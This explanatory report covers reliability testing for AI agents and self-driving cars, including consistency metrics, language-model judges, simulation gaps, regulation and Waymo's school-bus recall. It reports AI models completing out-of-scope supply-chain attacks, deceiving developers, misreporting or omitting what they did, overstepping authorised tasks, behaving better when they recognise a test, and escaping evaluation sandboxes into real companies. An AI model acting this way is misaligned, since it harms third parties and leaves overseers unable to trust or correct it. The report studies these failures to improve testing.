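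Five runs are too few to measure an agent's consistency on a single task well. An agent that succeeds at random half the time has a true consistency of 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average because the runs sometimes agree by chance. Rabanser and colleagues chose a formula that describes the observed runs, which is fine if it isn't read as an unbiased estimate of the agent's later behavior.

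An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to any task on which the runs disagreed, even one with four successes in five runs. Readers spotted the error. Scores for this kind of consistency range from 30% to 75% in the blog post, which used the old formula, and the corrected scores on the website range from 0.55 to 0.87.

The team also turned off random word choice where possible, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. A product that leaves random word choice on may well be less consistent.

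### Broken tools and reworded instructions

Nearly all the agents coped well with broken tools. This is less impressive than it sounds. The test program injected a fault into each tool call with a probability of 0.2, usually a timeout or a server error. But the published pseudocode then repeats the call up to three times before the agent sees anything, with chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 that the call recovers. The probability that a fault reaches the agent is therefore only

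0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021.

With automatic repeats, an agent making ten tool calls in a task would see at least one fault 19% of the time, compared with 89% without them. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, most runs with "faults" differed from normal runs only in being slower, so a high score is weak evidence that the agent can recover by itself.

Rewording the instructions caused more trouble than technical faults did, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write five versions of each task in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. They find it odd that agents handle technical failures but struggle with reworded instructions. A simple explanation is that, according to the pseudocode, the agents saw every reworded instruction but only a few of the faults.

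Some of the new versions changed the task. One original question concerns the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and Paris, which gives away the first two steps. Other changes could make a task harder without anyone noticing, so a person should check a sample before attributing a drop in accuracy to the agent.

### Why safety stays out of the average

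The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

with a severity of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Suppose one airline agent deletes a passenger's bookings without permission in 1% of runs, and another makes a minor mistake in 10%. The first scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. The second scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.975. The agent that deletes bookings ranks higher.

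Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters. In an average of four scores, the deleted bookings would lower the first agent's result by only 0.0025, less than it could gain by using time and money a little more evenly. The researchers want developers to treat safety as a separate condition, so that consistency cannot make up for a safety failure.

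This only partly solves the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. Four minor violations count as much as one severe one, but an airline may think that no number of slightly wrong refunds is as bad as a deleted booking. A developer who wants a hard limit should report the number of severe violations separately.

Small benchmarks also make severe violations easy to miss. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of runs would have about a 27% chance of committing none in 130 runs (five runs of each of 26 tasks), even if the runs were independent.

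### When breaking a rule helps to finish the job

On τ-bench, the judge checked whether agents got the customer's consent before changing bookings, handled the right amounts of money, verified identities and resisted pressure to make exceptions. The pressure could be an emotional appeal, a false claim of authority or a threat to complain. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones. On the Princeton team's website, the share of tasks without any violation ranges from 67% for the least accurate agent to 99% for the most accurate.

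The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of exact calculation. Getting the amount right is necessary both to follow the rule and to do the job, so a more capable agent will tend to be better at both. This reasoning doesn't apply when a rule makes the job harder to complete.

Developers build some of their own tests around this conflict. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a section on obeying restrictions includes a test of whether the model declines to exploit a *honeypot*, a planted temptation, while it works on difficult hacking problems. A section on deception includes a test with a broken search tool, where an honest agent would presumably have to admit that it couldn't search.

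The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in simulated cybersecurity tasks with a defined scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports how often each model completed a supply-chain attack outside that scope, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on:

| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
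|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (fewer tests) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers. In some runs it attacked even after being told that anything not listed was out of scope. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. These traces rule out the explanation that the model had simply misunderstood its instructions.

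The increase from 0% to 29.2% is harder to interpret. A model completes such an attack only if it attempts it and has the skill to finish it, so GPT-5.5 may have followed instructions more closely or just been less skilled. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would help to distinguish these explanations. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. The institute still regarded the attacks as failures to follow instructions.

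Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents passed work down a hierarchy of agents. In some hierarchies, more levels of delegation led to more violations of authority, even when the agents completed more of the work.

A test of this conflict needs to report completion and violations separately. An agent that does nothing would get a perfect score on violations alone, and a combined score can also mislead. Suppose agent A completes 90 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 18 of those 90, while agent B completes 60 and breaks a rule in one. If the score counts only tasks completed without a violation, A gets 72 and B gets 59, although A breaks rules 18 times as often.

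Rabanser and colleagues think their metrics could have revealed the weaknesses behind some well-known accidents. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation. Testing the Replit assistant with the same rule worded in several ways might have caught its problem. But the team matched the metrics to the accidents afterwards and didn't run them on either product, so their claim is a plausible guess at best.

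### Language models as judges

Reading thousands of traces takes people a long time, so testers often have a language model do it. In Rabanser and colleagues' study, GPT-4o received each trace with a list of rules. For each rule, it had to decide whether the agent had broken it, quote the evidence and rate the severity of any violation. The instructions also listed actions that don't count as violations, such as telling customers their own booking details or refusing a cancellation that the policy forbids.

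The team acknowledges that such a judge has reliability problems of its own and leaves validation by humans to future work. Errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a judge misses 20% of violations and wrongly reports one in 3% of clean runs. For an agent that breaks a rule in 2% of runs, it will report violations in

0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.5%

of them, and almost two thirds of these reports will be false alarms. If the developer then halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 3.8%. A real improvement could easily disappear in the noise. People can estimate both error rates by reading a random sample of the traces that the judge passed and another of those it failed.

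The way the judge's ratings are converted to the safety score is also questionable. GPT-4o rated the severity of errors from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe 6 to 8 as "high", with exposed personal data as an example. But the formula treats ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with a severity of 0.5. Two leaks of personal data, each rated 7, therefore count the same as one deleted database.

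Many rules can be checked without a language model. A program can compare a refund with the ticket price, or confirm that the identity check came before the first access to an account, much as testers use signal temporal logic to check the order of events in a drive. Testers can reserve a language-model judge for questions such as whether an agent gave in to an emotional appeal, and check a sample of its verdicts by hand. The judge should base its verdict on the log of tool calls rather than the agent's summary, because the summary may be false.

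### Wrong answer keys

An oracle that uses a fixed answer key can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and other researchers found errors, such as incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks. If the benchmark had rejected correct work on all 24, a perfect agent would have scored 52%.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore compared results on the remaining 26 tasks with results on all 50. Every agent was considerably more accurate on the 26 tasks, and nearly all scored better on predictability and safety. An agent that solves a task and reports that it is confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

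Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times is perfectly consistent even if a faulty answer key rejects it every time. Repeating a test to check whether an agent is erratic therefore can't reveal that the answer key is wrong.

Removing the 24 faulty tasks leaves only 26, so each one accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy and small differences between agents on τ-bench mean little. Correcting the faulty tasks would be better than dropping them, if the people who wrote the policy can agree on the right answers.

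### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user.

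The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain finds it hard to balance keeping an agent within its scope with letting it push through obstacles.

A technical fault and a deliberate limit can look alike to an agent. If a download fails, the agent should try again or look for another source when the server is busy, but stop and ask when the user has no right to the file. Training or testing that rewards only finished tasks will favour an agent that gets round both obstacles. Developers could test whether an agent distinguishes between them by using pairs of tasks that differ only in the reason for the obstacle, and requiring the agent to persist in one and stop in the other.

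OpenAI's decision shows that tests of conduct can stop the release of a more capable model. The standard the company applied is less clear, because the news reports describe it only in words and give no violation rates. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short, or whether GPT-6 Astra, already on the market, would have met the same standard.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It used the time in between to establish stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Some of these safeguards are outside the model. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before using the model more widely inside the company, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system called Control Room, which monitors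 the models' tasks and can stop them.

The safety card for the new release still records a problem with honest reporting. When reporting on their work, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol more often leave out obstacles they encountered. This resembles one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, although leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action. If an agent reports that a job is finished without mentioning that some checks wouldn't run, a programmer may put faulty code into use. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause.

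## Do results from a test hold in the real world?

Test results often don't hold in the real world. The simulated world may differ from the real one, the test may leave out part of the system, or the system may recognise the test and behave differently. When researchers ran the same scenarios in simulation and on physical cars, the simulators produced some failures that didn't happen in reality and missed others that did. Testers can estimate both kinds of error by repeating a sample of the tests with the real system, including tests it passed in simulation. It is mainly language models that recognise tests, and there is evidence that this makes their conduct look better than it is.

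### The same scenarios in simulation and on a real car

A *false alarm* is a failure in simulation that doesn't happen in reality. A *missed failure* is a real failure that the simulation doesn't show. False alarms waste developers' time, but missed failures can put an unsafe car on the road.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared a small physical car with a detailed simulation of it. They tested two driving systems, a single network that turned camera images into driving commands and a modular system that used lidar to find obstacles. They also tried two mixtures of simulation and reality. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, the real car moves but its software receives simulated sensor data. In *mixed reality*, the software receives real sensor data with simulated objects added.

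On the difficult track, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. The table gives the number of failed runs:

| System and place | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, difficult track | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, difficult track | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
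| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A developer who used only the simulator to choose a system for the difficult track would have chosen the wrong one. On an easier track, neither system failed in any kind of test, so a tester who ran only easy scenarios would have found perfect agreement between the kinds of test.

Mixed reality matched the real car every time, but these results come from only a few runs with one small car. The difference between 2 and 4 failures in 8 runs could easily be due to chance.

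Part of the mismatch came from how the car moved. The real car's turning radius, averaged over several steering angles, was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right, while the simulated car's was about 1 metre in either direction. Differences in what the sensors recorded mattered more, according to Lambertenghi and colleagues.

### Estimating false alarms and missed failures

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a similar comparison with a full-size Lincoln that ran Baidu's Apollo on a closed test track in California. While the car turned right at a junction, a pedestrian dummy started to cross, hesitated and moved on. The team first simulated 1,294 versions of this scenario. In 2% of them, the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which counted as unsafe. The team then chose seven versions and ran them 23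 times on the track:

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe in simulation** | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| **Safe in simulation** | 1 run | 14 runs |

One of the unsafe runs ended in a collision, after the car had braked and then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated.

The simulator seems to have done well, because five of the six unsafe runs came from scenarios that it had also shown to be unsafe. But those scenarios made up 8 of the 23 track runs and only 2% of the simulated tests, so a tester has to weight the results. Let q be the share of simulated tests that fail, f the share of those failures that are false alarms, and m the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. Then

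real failure rate = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)m.

With q = 0.02, f = 3/8 and m = 1/15, the real failure rate is 0.0125 + 0.0653, or about 8%. That is about four times the simulated rate, and only 16% of the real failures would have appeared in simulation.

This calculation shows how the method works but is a poor estimate for Apollo. The team picked the seven versions by hand, and the missed failure came from one picked because it was close to the unsafe ones. All five runs of clearly safe versions went well, but that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

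For a sound estimate, a tester would draw random samples from both the simulated failures and the simulated passes. The passes would take the most work, because showing with 95% confidence that m is below 1% takes about 300 track runs without a failure. In this study, eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs.

The track results also varied from run to run. In one scenario, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Possible causes include errors in the car's starting position and the need to start the dummy by hand. One simulated run and one real run can therefore differ by chance, so it is better to compare failure rates over several runs of each.

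Such comparisons are rare. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies and found only 8 that reported how often the car passed, failed or gave up control. Many compared images, speeds or paths instead. Those comparisons can mislead, because more realistic images may not change how the car behaves, and a small timing error can reverse the test result when the car only just stops in time. The review calls for collections of paired simulated and real runs, with all four numbers reported in a table like the one above.

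In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) give an example of formal reasoning about how simulated results correspond to real ones, and call it a first step. Carmakers have an interest in further work of this kind. Five practitioners at the company that worked with Song and colleagues rated 12 open questions about testing, and the credibility of simulation came third, with 4.20 out of 5.

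### Simulators that disagree with each other

Testing a scenario in a second simulator is much cheaper than testing it on a track. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran one lane-keeping system on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car left its lane in two of them but not in the third.

Across the experiments with MultiSim, a testing tool, only 47% of the failures found with a single simulator also occurred in the others. MultiSim raised the figure to 70% by running every scenario in two simulators during the search and favouring scenarios that gave similar results in both. An older method, which searches in two simulators separately and then combines the results, reached 65%, so most of the improvement seems to come from using a second simulator at all.

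Simulators can agree and still be wrong. If both assume that tyres grip as well in the wet as in the dry, they will make the same mistake on a wet road. Testers who favour results that the simulators agree on can also discard real failures. If only one simulator models wet tyres properly, a skid that appears only in that simulator looks like an error in it. Testers could run some of these disputed scenarios on a track, where they would also learn which simulator to trust.

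### Different verdicts on identical runs

A test is *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though nothing has changed. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which about a third of the driving scenarios run in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found only 1% to 5%, depending on what counted as a failure.

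Simulators can make identical test runs give different results through rounding, the order in which they process events, or delays in passing messages. So can the tested system. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift controller that assigns lifts using a genetic algorithm and can make different choices on identical runs, even though its simulator is deterministic.

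The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests. That makes sense for building a clean dataset, but it is risky for assessing a car, because the discarded scenarios may be those in which a slight delay decides whether the car stops in time. It is safer to repeat each scenario and report how often it fails. A scenario that fails in 10% of runs has a 73% chance of passing three times in a row, and a tester needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure.

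Repetition reduces only the random error. If the simulated brakes are too strong, they are too strong in every run.

### Combining a fast simulator with a realistic one

*Multi-fidelity testing* uses a fast, simple simulator for some scenarios and a slow, realistic one for the rest. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) developed a tool that chooses the simulator for each scenario. They tried it on two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX.

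The team first ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator and trained a classifier to predict whether the two would agree. During the search for failures, the tool uses the fast simulator only if the predicted probability of agreement is above 80%.

The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of these matching results were passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. In a task where another vehicle cut in front of the car, six searches that used only the fast simulator ran 3,675 tests and found no failures that also occurred in the realistic simulator. Searches in the realistic simulator found an average of 129 failures each.

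SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as searches that used only the realistic simulator, with 31% fewer realistic runs. The classifier explains only part of this gain. In a further experiment, the team compared SimFusion with choosing between the simulators at random. SimFusion found only 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. For FrenetiX, that implies random choice found about 36 failures per search, compared with 16 for the realistic simulator alone.

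The paired runs also take time. They took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini, while a single search took at most three, so the tool is worthwhile only if developers reuse the classifier for several searches.

When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of tests that the systems had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed in the realistic simulator in the emergency-braking task and 16% failed with FrenetiX. These failure rates would probably be lower in ordinary traffic than in a search for dangerous scenarios. The experiments compared simulators only with each other, so some failures confirmed in the realistic simulator may not happen on a road.

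### Stand-ins for sensors, users and services

Even a perfect simulator can't reveal a failure in a part that the test leaves out. The small modular car failed four of eight real runs on the difficult track, but when Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planning software the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs, both in simulation and in reality. The fault was therefore in perception, and a test with true positions would have missed it. LawBreaker's tests of Apollo also used true positions, so they couldn't reveal perception failures either.

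Replacing a part of a system is a good way to locate a fault, but the test result doesn't apply to the part that was replaced. According to the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, Euro NCAP's protocol for virtual tests allows ideal perception within a set procedure, and passing under that procedure doesn't show that a car's perception is robust.

Tests of language-model agents usually simulate the users and services that the agents deal with. A simulated airline passenger may give the right booking number and answer every question, while real passengers misremember dates and change their minds. A simulated payment service may have only two outcomes, paying a refund or reporting an error. A real one can also pay the refund and then lose the connection before confirming it, so an agent that tries again pays twice. Testers can build such faults into the simulation only if they know about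 them, for example from the real service's error logs.

### From simulation to supervised use

Developers can bring the missing parts back in stages. This is a typical order for a car:

| Stage | Car's computer | Car's motion | Sensor data | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Replaced | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
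| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real | Real, with added objects | Partly simulated |
| Test track | Real | Real | Real | Dummies or staged traffic |
| Supervised driving | Real | Real | Real | Real |

Readers can't tell from these names which parts of a test are real. The small car's driving software, for instance, ran on a separate workstation even in the "real" tests. A test report should therefore list the parts that were simulated or replaced.

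A test track brings back real physics and real sensors, but not the variety of a street. In the Apollo tests, the dummy moved in a straight line along a pulley, and the track limited cars to less than 30 miles per hour.

In supervised driving tests, a self-driving car travels in real traffic with a person who can take over. Taking over protects the public but ends the test early. If the person brakes, nobody knows whether the car would have stopped by itself. Testers can reconstruct the situation in a simulator to find out, but the answer then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

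An airline could introduce an agent in a similar way. The agent might first propose replies to real requests while staff do the work. It could then make each change only after approval, and later handle a few customers alone with a low limit on refunds. The first stage doesn't test how the agent deals with the consequences of its own mistakes, and testing a steering network offline has the same weakness.

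Developers can also use each stage to check the one before it. If they repeat a random sample of simulated tests on the track, they can estimate the simulation's false alarms and missed failures. They may have to repeat some of these paired tests after an update.

### Language models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time and people would do so 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both recognised tests more easily in agent tasks than in chats.

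Training can increase a model's awareness that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run at OpenAI. Such counts usually rely on what a model writes in its reasoning, so they can miss cases in which it recognises a test without mentioning it.

There is also evidence that models behave differently when they believe they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from the same two organisations trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models often wrote that they were probably in a test. When the researchers manipulated this belief, covert actions became rarer if the models thought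 they were being tested and more common if they did not. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

The size of the distortion depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose it breaks a rule in 10% of runs when it notices nothing and in 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate is

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%,

which is fairly close to 10%. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate is 1.9%, and the model looks about five times as well behaved as it is.

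Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In a simulated hacking task, a model that recognises the simulation might attack a forbidden target because the attack can't harm anyone. This is one reason the UK's AI Security Institute was cautious about its results for GPT-6 Astra. Testers therefore can't just assume that a model behaves worse in real use than in tests and add a safety margin.

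### Volkswagen's emissions software

Even products without a language model can behave differently in a test. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test. The emission controls worked fully during the test but less effectively on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

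Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to lower their emissions during laboratory tests, whereas a language model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. In both cases, repeating a black-box test doesn't reveal the problem, just as Volkswagen's cars would have passed the laboratory test however many times it was run.

Independent researchers helped uncover the problem by measuring exhaust gases while the cars drove on ordinary roads. The closest equivalent for an agent is to apply the same oracle to a sample of its real work, with suitable protection for users' data. If the agent breaks rules much more often in real work than in comparable test tasks, the test results don't hold, whatever the reason. Developers can also mix real and test transcripts and ask people or another model to pick out the tests. If the tests are easy to pick out, they need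 more realistic tasks.

### Tests that reached real systems

Unlike a driving simulator, a realistic test of AI agents can harm real systems outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated during a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated the attack, said the attack's main purpose seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations with misconfigured environments.

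In these cases, both the test environment and the agents failed. If the instructions describe every target as simulated but the network is open, an agent may attack a real company while treating it as part of the exercise in its written reasoning.

Testers should therefore block outside connections with controls the agent can't change, and check those controls with an ordinary program before the agent starts. Passwords and keys in the test should work nowhere else, and the scorer should run on a separate system. An outside connection should stop the run automatically, whereas in OpenAI's September incident it only triggered an alert.

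Strict isolation can make it easier for an AI system to recognise a test, because a website that never loads is a strong clue. Testers can reduce this problem by filling the isolated environment with realistic copies of websites, documents and error messages.

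## What do regulators require, and what happens when a deployed system breaks a rule?

European law requires companies to test some AI systems against targets set in advance before selling them, and an authority must approve a self-driving car before it goes on the market. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, usually steps in after something has gone wrong. For example, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in autumn 2025, and a year after the company changed the software, NHTSA was still asking whether the change had worked.

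### Testing duties in the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires providers to test *high-risk* systems, such as programs that sort job applications or assess people's creditworthiness, before they go on the market. The tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose.

Setting the threshold before testing is important because a provider that has seen the results can pick a threshold its system meets. But the Act lets the provider choose the threshold and doesn't state how much confidence the tests must give. A provider that promises at most one failure in 100 uses needs only about a tenth as many failure-free tests as one that promises at most one in 1,000. Either could comply with Article 9 if it can argue that its threshold is appropriate.

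Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must cope as well as possible with errors inside it and in its environment, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. This is hard to show by testing a model alone, so the wording favours system-level tests, although the Act doesn't use that term.

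The Act addresses fairness mainly in its rules on data and documentation. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and their technical documentation must include the metrics they used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". The Act doesn't specify which notion of fairness to measure or how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

If a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, the system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The provider can hardly know whether an update affects compliance without testing the updated system.

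Companies originally had to comply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The duties don't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

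### Approval in Europe, self-certification in America

In 2022, the EU adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles, at first only for small series. An approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety concept and safety management, tests the vehicle on a track and on roads, and checks whether the manufacturer's simulations are credible. After approval, the manufacturer must keep reporting on safety in use. This evidence covers the whole system, but it isn't enough to measure rare failures. The regulation mentions 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indication of acceptable risk. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, so the authority has to rely heavily on audits and on the manufacturer's reasoning.

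The regulation also contains a moral rule. If human lives are at risk whichever way the car goes, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics. Germany's Road Traffic Act has had a similar rule since 2021. An authority can look for such weighting in the design documents. But a car with no weighting by age could comply with this rule and still put children at greater risk if its camera misses them more often than it misses adults.

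UN Regulation 157, from 2020, covers automated lane keeping, and a 2022 amendment raised its speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h. It forbids the system to cause foreseeable and preventable collisions. For vehicles that cut in, its guidance defines "preventable" with a model of a human driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 to start braking. If the car is closing in at 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the driver starts braking. A collision that this driver would have avoided counts as preventable, so testers have a usable way to judge the system's response to cut-ins. UN negotiators have also drafted a regulation for automated driving in general.

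American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags but don't include a driving test for automated systems. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo and Tesla asked Congress in February 2026 to set federal safety standards for self-driving cars.

NHTSA can open an investigation when it suspects a defect. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it and recall the vehicles, and it can repair software with an over-the-air update. A defect qualifies if it creates an unreasonable risk of an accident, even if it hasn't caused one.

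### What the standards add

Technical standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The oldest of the main standards is IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems. At the strictest of its four levels, a function that runs continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. The standard requires developers to validate the complete safety system and analyse the effects of every later change. It was written for conventional software, and at all but the lowest level it advises against using AI to correct faults.

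ISO 21448 covers danger from systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. Developers must show that known hazardous scenarios are under control, and must search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles and connects evidence about the components' data and training to the vehicle's safety requirements.

Two ISO/IEC documents cover AI systems in general. ISO/IEC 25059 lists qualities that an AI system can have, including robustness and "societal and ethical risk mitigation", but sets no pass mark for any of them. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 describes ways of testing AI-based systems, including metamorphic testing. It is a technical report, so it contains advice but no requirements.

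UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is the most explicit about the system as a whole. It requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a particular use and environment, with evidence for every step. It doesn't prescribe road tests or a maximum crash rate.

### How a safety case uses test results

Suppose a company wants to show that its robotaxi obeys the law on school buses. In the United States, drivers have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the bus has finished. The company might divide its argument like this:

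| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The car recognises a stopped bus and its signals | Tests of the vision network, runs with real buses |
| It stops and stays stopped until the signals end | Simulated and track runs that last for the whole bus stop |
| Wrong advice from remote staff doesn't make it drive on | Runs in which staff deliberately give wrong answers |
| Each software update preserves these properties | The same tests repeated on the new version |
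| The company soon notices violations on the road | Monitoring, police citations, reports from schools |

Accurate image recognition supports only the first claim, so the car can still break the law if the second or third is false. The company also has to explain why its test scenarios resemble real streets and why the results apply to the software now in the cars. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step, which is harder with a single figure for overall safety.

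The claims also have to be kept up to date. UL 4600 calls for indicators that show during operation whether a claim still holds. For the second claim, a suitable indicator is the number of illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with a stopped bus. If this rate exceeds the stated limit, the claim is false, even if earlier tests supported it.

A safety case can include a claim about fairness, for example that the rate of dangerous encounters is about the same for children and adults. But a company could leave this out and still argue coherently that the total risk is acceptable, so an assessor would have to ask for the fairness claim.

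### A car that thought it was in the way

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side. It passed close to children getting off and went past the extended stop arm.

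NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Austin's school district, Austin ISD, has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it could count illegal passes better than most districts. Its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listed 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

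Waymo explains the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a function that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. It had run for some time without causing this problem, until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. A car correctly waiting for a school bus could then treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on to make room.

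In these cases the car had recognised the bus and begun to yield. The failure came from a new prediction method combined with an older courtesy function, and each may have seemed to work when tested separately. The report doesn't describe the tests Waymo ran before the August release, so it isn't clear whether the tests left out this situation or included it but missed the fault.

### The update and the recall

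Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and wrote a fix, which the company installed in stages between 5 and 17 November. The updated software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for other vehicles over waiting for a school bus with active signals.

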